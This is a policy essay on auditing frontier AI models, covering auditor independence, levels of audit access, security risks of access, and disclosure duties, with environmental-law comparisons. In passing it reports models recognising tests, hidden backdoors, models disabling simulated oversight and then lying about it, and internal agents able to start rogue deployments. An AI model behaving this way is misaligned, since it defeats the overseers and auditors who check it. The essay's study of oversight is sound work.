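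Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for gathering and documenting evidence, but frontier AI has no equivalent for deciding whether a model is safe. Some narrower standards are appearing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House Accord needs firmer rules and describes a new service that combines a common type of examination of a company's controls with a certification for AI agents, which includes retesting every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from firmer rules. Still, quarterly retesting suits a product that changes every few months better than a yearly audit does.

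The objection is a good reason to start with narrow questions and make frameworks more precise, but a weaker reason to wait, because auditors and companies will learn what the standards should be partly by doing audits.

### When the company picks its own auditor

Critics worry more about independence. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and banning fees that depend on the result doesn't change that, because the company can still hire someone else. Desai describes two less obvious problems, neither of which the accord addresses. A firm may audit controls it helped design, and a company may agree to an audit so narrow that customers mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

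On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the work partly as a way of keeping its promise under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the magazine criticises come from the assessors' own announcements.

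Goodfire is the clearest case of the overlap that Desai worries about. It will monitor and debug OpenAI's training, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's researchers. Its work could well make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge later whether the training was adequate.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls all four assessors good picks and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to bring them in. But he also argues that the programme falls well short of the access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI's published protocols include disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right at least allows an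 assessor to tell readers when it can't see something.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It divides them into three tiers, which Infobae describes in *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, but those in the middle tier don't. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has a team of six with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require redactions in a few categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

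Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which has no power to order it to do anything.

Accenture's independence is harder to judge. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so an evaluation that frightened those businesses could hurt its other work. The Illinois ban on a financial interest "in the other party" might not cover the joint investment, because the companies would be investing in a shared project rather than in each other.

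### Proposals to supervise the auditors

*The Great American AI Act*, a draft published by Rep. Trahan's office, would have the federal government oversee AI auditors directly. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress released it for discussion in 2026, and it has no legal force and could still change. According to DLA Piper's summary, the government would license "independent verification organizations", and large developers would have to hire one to audit them. Developers would choose their auditor from an approved list, and an auditor that was too lenient would risk losing its licence.

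The Cato Institute prefers the accord because it lets companies choose an auditor that has no government licence. Licensing does have drawbacks. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so a slow or demanding licensing process could leave developers with almost nobody to hire. An administration could also refuse a licence to an organisation whose findings embarrassed it.

Financial auditing offers a precedent. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. The next year Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Congress also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required audit firms to change the lead partner every five years, and had a committee of independent directors hire the auditor. Companies still pay their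 auditors. The accord borrows the idea of a board committee, but only to receive the reports, and its text doesn't specify who hires the auditor.

A state could go further and assign auditors itself. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act. If lawmakers amended the Act, the state could also collect auditors' fees from developers and choose the auditors. An auditor would then have no reason to please the company, though it might want to please the state.

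Lawmakers will also have to decide what a company gets for passing an audit. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by approved private bodies a defence in some injury lawsuits. That would encourage companies to accept audits, but an injured user's family could lose their case because of a certificate whose supporting evidence they had never seen.

### The auditor in the example

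The auditor in the invented case wants the transcripts of the self-harm tests and direct access to Model B. Whether it gets them depends on its contract, because no US law yet gives it a right to either. The Illinois duty, which isn't in force yet, and the accord address other dangers. Under the EU's Code, evaluators could ask for access to the model, but only if the company treats this kind of harm as a systemic risk. If it did, the family's lawsuit would make it harder for the company to use Model A as the safe reference model.

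The auditor has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The company presumably wants to announce an independent audit on release day, and it would struggle to find another auditor in six weeks. The auditor could ask for the right to test the final version with the website's standing instructions, to publish without the company's approval, and to describe anything it wasn't allowed to see. It should also keep the scope small. Transluce has allowed six weeks just to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

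If the results are bad, the auditor can tell the company's management and, if its contract allows, the board. The company can still release Model B on schedule. The auditor can't warn the subscriber or the charity without breaking its promise of confidentiality, and the whistleblower rules in the Illinois Act cover only the developer's employees.

A contract doesn't block a subpoena, however. The attorney general could demand the report from the company or the auditor, and the family could ask for the parts that compare Model B with Model A. The company might try to prevent this by having its lawyers commission the audit and then claiming that the report is confidential legal advice. Capital One tried something similar after a data breach in 2019, when its lawyers commissioned the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report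 because the bank would have needed one like it even without a lawsuit. A company that has promised the White House an outside audit would face the argument that it needed the audit anyway.

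## How much access a useful audit of a new model needs

The auditor in the example still has to decide what to ask the company for. A contract for "access to Model B" could mean only an ordinary login or could include the company's training records. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate."

### From the chatbot to the company's files

An auditor who has only the released product can hold simulated conversations with it and see how it treats users with all its safeguards on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such an audit can give a warning only after launch. Limits on customer messages may also leave the auditor with too few conversations to tell a real difference from chance. And when the product refuses a request, the auditor can't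 tell whether the model is unable to help or a filter stopped it.

Access before release removes some of these problems, especially if the auditor can also query a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing that version shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. Testing Model B without the website's standing instructions is also useful, because other businesses may build products on the model with their own instructions.

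Querying still has limits, because nobody can try every possible input, and it is unreliable for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, liken this kind of testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. That criticism is fair for hidden abilities but less fair for how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, where the harm comes from the replies themselves, which the auditor can read.

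Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It can help an auditor tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. It can also contain signs that the model is treating a prompt as a possible test, which matters because models may behave differently when they recognise one. But the written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer.

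An auditor can look further inside a model by recording its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. These may reveal something that its answers do not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

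Their own experiments suggest that access to a model's internals helps with some questions much more than others. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, its number of queries and how much of the model it could see. When the task was to catch four open language models lying, access to one internal layer brought most of the benefit. More access didn't always help with kinds of lie that weren't in the auditor's training data. When the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals. The models in the second task were tiny, so that result may not apply to a chatbot.

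An auditor with fine-tuning access can train the model further on chosen examples. If a little training brings back a behaviour that the developer says it removed, the developer had probably only suppressed it. This test matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter the behaviour.

An auditor can use training records and staff interviews to trace where a behaviour came from and to check whether the company ran its tests as it described. These sources can't show how the finished model responds, and the auditor depends on the company to keep good records and hand them over. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have told evaluators more than basic facts about its training data, such as which topics it had excluded.

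Interviews can help a company find its own mistakes as well as inform the auditor. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews. The questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about training methods that might make the chain of thought harder to monitor.

### Access Levels and AI Assurance Levels

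Charnock and colleagues group these forms of access into three Access Levels:

- **Access Level 1** lets evaluators query the model before release, including helpful-only versions and versions saved during training. They can read the chain of thought, and they get the standing instructions and a good deal of information about the safeguards.
- **Access Level 2** adds fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word the model chooses, and detailed descriptions of how the company ran its own tests.
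- **Access Level 3** adds the activations, full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

Evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They think Level 1 might suit a minor update, Level 2 a model with much greater abilities, and Level 3 a launch decision that depends on the results. They accept that others may read the Code differently.

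The levels fit Model B awkwardly because Charnock and colleagues designed them with dangerous abilities in mind. An auditor gets the company's test transcripts only at Level 3, since a transcript about a pathogen could help someone make a weapon. A transcript of a chatbot comforting a simulated user is much less dangerous. Charnock and colleagues say that companies needn't offer the same level of access in every respect, so the auditor can reasonably ask for the transcripts without asking for the activations.

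An Access Level describes what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| AI Assurance Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, the chain of thought, some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
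| 2: moderate | Months | Some view of the internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems in unsampled files; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Full view of every model, power to examine any system or decision | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
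| 4: very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues say the cost figures are very uncertain. They recommend the lowest level as a minimum for frontier AI and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible but could become feasible in 2027 with heavy investment.

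At the lowest level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust, and their conclusion covers one system for a short time. At higher levels, they also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. This matters when a developer keeps producing new snapshots until launch.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to cover emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm, two risks the three state laws leave out. An auditor could therefore examine Model B's self-harm tests at any of the four levels.

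### What outside testers have received

The Code of Practice treats four weeks (20 business days) as the normal minimum for testing most systemic risks. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. With less than three weeks, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. They can find obvious faults, but they have little confidence in a clean result.

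Apollo Research, one of Sonnet 4.5's outside testers, had less than a week to test the model. It found low rates of deception but was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that the developer's full reports and transcripts could help evaluators tell whether a model behaves well generally or only when it recognises a test.

Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators received only the access that ordinary users have. The few with early access usually got it no more than a few weeks before launch and could only query the model. Developers also changed models during tests, faults appeared after hours of running, and providers switched to weaker versions at busy times without saying so. An auditor comparing two models could mistake any of these problems for a difference between them.

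Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A team with this level of access can check the company's account against its logs, but it can't test whether the model would do the same thing again.

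Some access has improved since January. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. The main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. An auditor with only the released products couldn't have reached that conclusion, because it depends on what the companies do internally. METR repeated the exercise between August and October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

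### The security objection

Companies refuse deep access mainly because it could help someone steal or misuse the model. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and its full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could also use it to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked report on how to get past a safeguard would help others do so. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

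Much of this depends on how the company grants access. Meta's researchers had the files. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor run tests remotely, including tests that read the activations. This prevents the simplest kind of theft, although an auditor who sees enough of the model's internal values may still work out parts of its design. The company can also have the auditor work at its offices. Tlaie and Farrell called that the preferred arrangement in 2025 but thought it unfeasible at the time. The Hugging Face investigators have since worked that way.

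The most detailed attempt to weigh these dangers is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) match eight kinds of access with eight security risks and rate most pairings low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

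Permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Permission to read the internals is rated high-risk for theft of the model and accidental exposure. Querying the model and seeing its test results are the least dangerous overall. Querying is rated high-risk only for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and seeing test results is rated high-risk only for accidental exposure.

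Hurel and colleagues conclude that companies should match their precautions to the access they grant instead of restricting everything. They make three broad recommendations:

- Developers, evaluators and governments should agree on common terms for access, perhaps the three Access Levels, and on which tests need which level.
- They should set shared rules for granting, monitoring and ending access. Evaluators would ask only for what their tests require, logins would expire automatically, and both sides would agree in advance how to report a breach or a dangerous discovery.
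- They should collect evidence from real evaluations, share information about incidents and keep revising the matrix.

The last recommendation matters most because the ratings are still untested. Hurel and colleagues based them on published research, known incidents and consultation with 39 experts, and describe them as "indicative". Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents they cite didn't involve outside evaluators. Nobody has published figures on how often evaluators leak secrets or how well the proposed precautions work. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access developers must grant, but the report argues against blanket restrictions.

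Governments can also cut off an auditor's access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid problems in complying. A similar order could cause an auditor with foreign staff, or based outside the United States, to lose access to a model halfway through a test.

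Security is therefore a weak reason to refuse the auditor of Model B the self-harm transcripts or the chance to query the model. A better objection is that the company's staff must set up the access and answer questions during the busiest weeks before a launch. The company could reduce that burden by appointing one person to deal with the auditor.

### The least that would do for Model B

The auditor's main task is to run the same conversations through Model A and Model B. The company must therefore keep Model A available to the auditor after withdrawing it from customers, and the contract should say so. The conversations should be long, since the injured user talked with Model A for months. The auditor should run them with and without the website's standing instructions, and with the memory feature on and off.

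The family could share the user's real conversations. The auditor could cut them off at the worst moments and compare how each model replies next. Model A's earlier replies would still be in the conversation and might influence Model B, so this test couldn't replace fresh conversations.

A margin of 14 points either way, like the one on Fable 5.1's self-harm score, corresponds to about 50 independent conversations at the usual 95% confidence level, and cutting it to 3 points would take about 1,000. The rate of bad responses is an average over many replies, much like the gap between groups that Goyal and colleagues estimated. If their result carries over, the auditor should negotiate for more queries before asking to see activations.

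The auditor also needs these things from the company:

- All the self-harm transcripts for each snapshot of Model B that the company tested, along with the grading rubric, so that the company can't choose which results to show.
- The chain of thought in the auditor's own tests, to look for signs that Model B recognises them.
- A written account of which of Model A's outputs, rewards and safeguards the company reused, and an interview with an engineer who can explain it.

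The comparison shows whether the two models share the fault. The written account and the interview help explain why, and suggest where else to look. The auditor doesn't need the weights, fine-tuning access or the full training data. The auditor would have reason to ask for activations if Model B did well but often mentioned being tested in its chain of thought.

Six weeks contain 30 business days, so a 20-day audit fits if it starts within the first two weeks. The company may still be changing Model B at that point, so the auditor should repeat a sample of the conversations on the final version before launch, and again on the public chatbot afterwards.

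With this much access, a bad result would be more reliable than a good one. If Model B encourages suicidal thoughts in many conversations, the transcripts prove it, regardless of what the auditor wasn't allowed to see. If it never does, the auditor can say only that the fault didn't appear in these conversations, and must report how many there were and which version of the model was tested.

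## Whether a speculative risk justifies a right to know

The auditor is testing Model B for a fault that the family blames for a real injury. Model B might also be the company's first model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has suffered that harm or complained about it, and Model A's record provides little evidence about the risk if Model A was too weak at biology to help.

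A risk is established if the same model or a closely similar one has caused documented harm, and speculative if people infer it from tests, theory or trends, with no documented harm of that kind. The largest risks are speculative, and they become established only when the harm happens. Giving outsiders a stronger right to information about established risks seems natural, but it would leave them with a weaker right where the potential harm is greatest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose rules that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed in the meantime.

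### From documented harm to extrapolation

Some AI risks have already harmed people. Chatbots confidently make things up, and Bengio and colleagues list examples including invented precedents in legal briefs, medical misdiagnoses and a nonexistent fare discount for bereaved passengers. Newer models generally make fewer of these mistakes, but even the leading ones have still made them at significant rates. If a developer fine-tunes and releases a model that makes such mistakes, the expectation that the new version will make them too rests on past evidence rather than theory.

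The harm the family alleges is less firmly established. The press has reported isolated cases of psychosis and suicide among chatbot users, but Bengio and colleagues found no systematic studies and no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 490,000 people, show signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. That figure measures how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, not how it affects them.

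The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from laboratories. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. "Uplift" studies compare how well people with a model and people with only the internet do harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. A recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially, while earlier, often smaller studies had found little or no effect. A novice with good instructions would still have to get the equipment and materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much that would hold them back.

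Loss of control is among the more speculative risks. In this scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find it implausible. The argument relies partly on extrapolating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and partly on experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. METR later found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which makes the risk somewhat less speculative.

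A speculative risk can quickly become a documented one. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack on its own in the real world. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. A right to information that covered only documented harm would have given outsiders nothing about this risk until after the attack.

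### How one successor can carry both kinds of risk

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model's reasoning version as "High capability" for biological risk and switched on extra safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons-related abilities. The August version of GPT-5 also did badly on OpenAI's tests of mental health conversations, the same kind of conversation at issue in the lawsuits over its predecessor, GPT-4o.

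To check for an inherited fault, outsiders need a comparison of the old model with the new one, and they can use the earlier injuries to decide what to look for. For a new ability, the old model's clean record may mean only that it wasn't capable enough to do the harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. Only tests of the new model can show what it can newly do, and outsiders may not know which tests to ask for.

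### Environmental laws that don't wait for an injury

Environmental law has dealt with this problem for about fifty years, and its rules ask for very different amounts of evidence.

Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, as EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* explains. The duty has applied since January 1, 1977, even if no injury has occurred and no one has asked for the information.

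Evidence of a risk must amount to more than a worry. Under EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), a company must report if it learns that a chemical with known serious effects has spread widely and unexpectedly, and that people or wildlife have been significantly exposed or are substantially likely to be. Finding the chemical in the environment isn't enough by itself.

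Companies have 30 days to report, and EPA warns that deliberately or carelessly avoiding the information does not excuse a failure to report. If an employee raises a concern internally and the company doesn't pass it on, the company must tell the employee that they have a protected right to report to EPA directly. The Act generally prevents companies from keeping health and safety studies confidential, although they can protect details of how they make a chemical.

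An equivalent rule for AI would cover only some laboratory findings. An uplift study in which a model gave novices substantial help might reasonably support the conclusion that the model poses a substantial risk. A developer's statement that it "couldn't rule out" such help probably wouldn't, because the statement describes a lack of evidence.

Firms must report to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) even if there is no evidence that a particular factory is dangerous. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Toxics Release Inventory*, it applies to firms with 10 or more employees that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise use more than 10,000 pounds. They report their releases annually, and EPA publishes the figures.

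Officials make the scientific judgement earlier, when they decide which chemicals to list. EPA announced that it would list one industrial chemical, PFHxS-Na, after settling on its toxicity value, according to The National Law Review's *EPA Adds PFHxS-Na to Toxics Release Inventory* (2026). Its threshold is only 100 pounds.

The state AI laws also use size, measured in computing power, to decide who must report. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, while a weight in pounds measures the amount of a chemical already listed as toxic.

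The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they carry out or approve a major project that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Under White House regulations in force from 1986 until the Trump administration withdrew them in 2025, these could include an unlikely catastrophe, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it wasn't "pure conjecture".

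Courts have disagreed about how to apply this idea to deliberate attacks. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission couldn't refuse to consider a terrorist attack on a store of spent nuclear fuel. The court said the Commission could analyse such a risk without putting a precise number on it, and that security concerns might limit what the public could see. Another appeals court ruled the other way in 2009, in a case about renewing a reactor's licence. The same dispute could arise over an AI model that a terrorist might misuse, but the Act applies only to federal action, and no federal agency has to approve Model B.

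The Aarhus Convention, which most European countries have joined but the United States has not, requires the least evidence. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information "without an interest having to be stated". The authority normally has a month to answer. If a threat to health or the environment is imminent, the authority must immediately give the people who may be affected any information that would help them protect themselves.

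The Convention's exceptions are as relevant to AI as the right itself. An authority may withhold unfinished material, which would probably include a draft risk assessment, as well as commercial secrets and information that a third party gave it voluntarily. But it can't use commercial secrecy to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment, and it must interpret every exception narrowly. A similar AI law could protect a developer's training methods but not its safety results. The Convention itself wouldn't help the charity, because it covers environmental information held by public bodies, not a company's tests of a chatbot.

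### What publishing pollution data achieved

The Toxics Release Inventory has the longest record of results. Its first data, published in 1989, showed 22,000 facilities producing around 6 billion pounds of reportable substances, according to Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure*. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports that releases fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023. Over the last ten of those years, total releases fell by 21% and air releases by 32%.

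It isn't clear how much disclosure contributed to the decline. EPA's *Air Releases* attributes the recent fall in air releases mainly to electric utilities emitting less hydrochloric and sulfuric acid. Utilities that burn only natural gas don't have to report, so a company that replaces a coal plant with a gas plant disappears from the data. EPA also regulates air pollution directly under the Clean Air Act.

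*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* links oil refineries' reports to census data on each plant to try to separate the effect of disclosure from that of ordinary limits on other pollutants. It concludes that refineries became much cleaner, but largely as a side effect of those limits. Disclosure may have helped, most probably because state and local governments used the data.

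Some of the reported decline in toxic releases may not have happened. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimates that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts came from facilities that dropped below the reporting thresholds and stopped reporting. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that the large reported drops didn't always appear in the readings.

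Disclosure can also improve the number a company reports without reducing the danger. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that when states spread the raw data more widely, companies released fewer pounds of chemicals but the health risk hardly changed. The Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* found a similar problem with a greenhouse gas law. Companies cut emission rates at power plants that had to report, but rates rose by 25% to 60% at their plants below the reporting threshold. An AI developer could respond to published self-harm scores by training its model to do well on those tests.

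Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found that factories' toxic emissions fell when states introduced or strengthened freedom of information laws. Comparisons of facilities across state borders suggest that the laws caused the decline. The effect was concentrated in states with lenient environmental policies, so a right to information may matter most where regulation is weak.

Companies also differ in how they respond. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), the business professors Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell report that after the government added chemicals to the list, plants close to their company's headquarters improved more than distant ones, and privately owned plants did better than those of publicly traded companies. Large plants did worse than small ones only where few other businesses were nearby, perhaps because a dominant local employer can ignore its neighbours.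 A handful of developers dominate frontier AI, so public pressure alone might not move them much either.

Public access to risk estimates also depends on the government continuing to publish them. Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the agency's estimates, which communities had relied on for decades, are missing this year.

### The case for asking early

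Casper and colleagues argue that the amount of evidence needed to justify a law depends on the kind of law. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. Scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt disclosure rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. An unnecessary disclosure rule would mean extra paperwork for some companies.

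Outsiders can't supply evidence of a risk when developers control the records. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other developers and researchers couldn't learn from it.

Lawyers also often advise companies not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote published legal guidance that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help an opponent in court. A company that follows such advice will have fewer records for anyone to request. Casper and colleagues therefore propose 15 duties that would apply whatever the suspected risk, including registering models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and letting courts compare developers' safety documents. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted versions of several of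 these duties.

Casper and colleagues wrote partly in response to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others said that policies involving a heavy commitment should rest on strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues objected that the article's proposed next steps were too vague and that five of its authors hadn't disclosed ties to AI companies. The website later added a general note about unlisted affiliations.

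Bommasani and 19 co-authors took a position closer to theirs in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They argued that evidence should shape policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster, for example through testing before release, more disclosure by developers and legal protection for outside researchers. The two groups still differ in emphasis, but neither thinks governments should wait for proof of harm before asking developers for information.

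### The case for waiting

The best-known critics of laws on catastrophic AI risk were mostly objecting to requirements stronger than disclosure. In 2024 the Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed a California bill, SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The bill would have required developers to take safety precautions and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

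Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to check them against. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what AI adds to the risks of ordinary software. These objections apply to disclosure too, because lawmakers who can't say how likely a danger is will struggle to say which records bear on it, and may collect the wrong ones for years.

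Disclosure also costs money. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Logomasini, 2010) cites estimates of up to nearly $1 billion a year for the inventory and up to $3.4 billion for all of EPA's right-to-know rules. Logomasini criticises the programme and these are the highest estimates, but they show that paperwork can be expensive when thousands of businesses must do it. The AI laws apply to far fewer companies.

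Tests for rare faults produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 new models has a dangerous fault, and a test detects 90% of the faulty models but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. A regulator could order a second test before acting, but a customer who reads only the first result might abandon a safe model for a worse one.

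Companies fear that people will use a broad right to information to look for grounds to sue. A developer might then run fewer optional tests, so outsiders would have a right to records that were never created. US chemical law doesn't let a company excuse itself by avoiding information, but that rule works only if officials can tell what the company avoided. A requirement to run specific tests is easier to enforce, as long as experts agree on which tests matter.

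The most serious objection to a right to know is that the information could leak, and leaks matter most for the most speculative harms. A detailed account of how a model helped novices with virology could help someone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers sometimes publish few or no details of such tests, and that a study of real weapons-making could break national security laws or treaties.

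### Putting numbers on two risks

An invented calculation shows how the size of a loss can make up for its low probability:

Value of disclosure = probability of harm × loss × chance that disclosure reveals the fault × chance that revealing it averts the harm

Suppose a successor model has a 2% chance of repeating its predecessor's harm, which would cost $50 million, and a 0.01% chance of contributing to a $10 billion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 million in both cases. If disclosure has a 60% chance of revealing the fault, and revealing it has a 50% chance of averting the harm, disclosure is worth $1 million × 0.6 × 0.5, or $300,000, in each case.

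| Risk | Probability | Loss | Value of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the earlier harm | 2% | $50 million | $300,000 |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $10 billion | $300,000 |
| Catastrophe, if the true probability is ten times lower | 0.001% | $10 billion | $30,000 |
| Catastrophe, if the true probability is ten times higher | 0.1% | $10 billion | $3 million |

Disclosure could be worth as much for the catastrophe as for the repeated harm, so a low probability alone doesn't rule out a right to know. But the estimate of the catastrophe's probability is much less reliable. The company could base the 2% on its experience with Model A and would probably not be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas nobody has comparable experience of the catastrophe.

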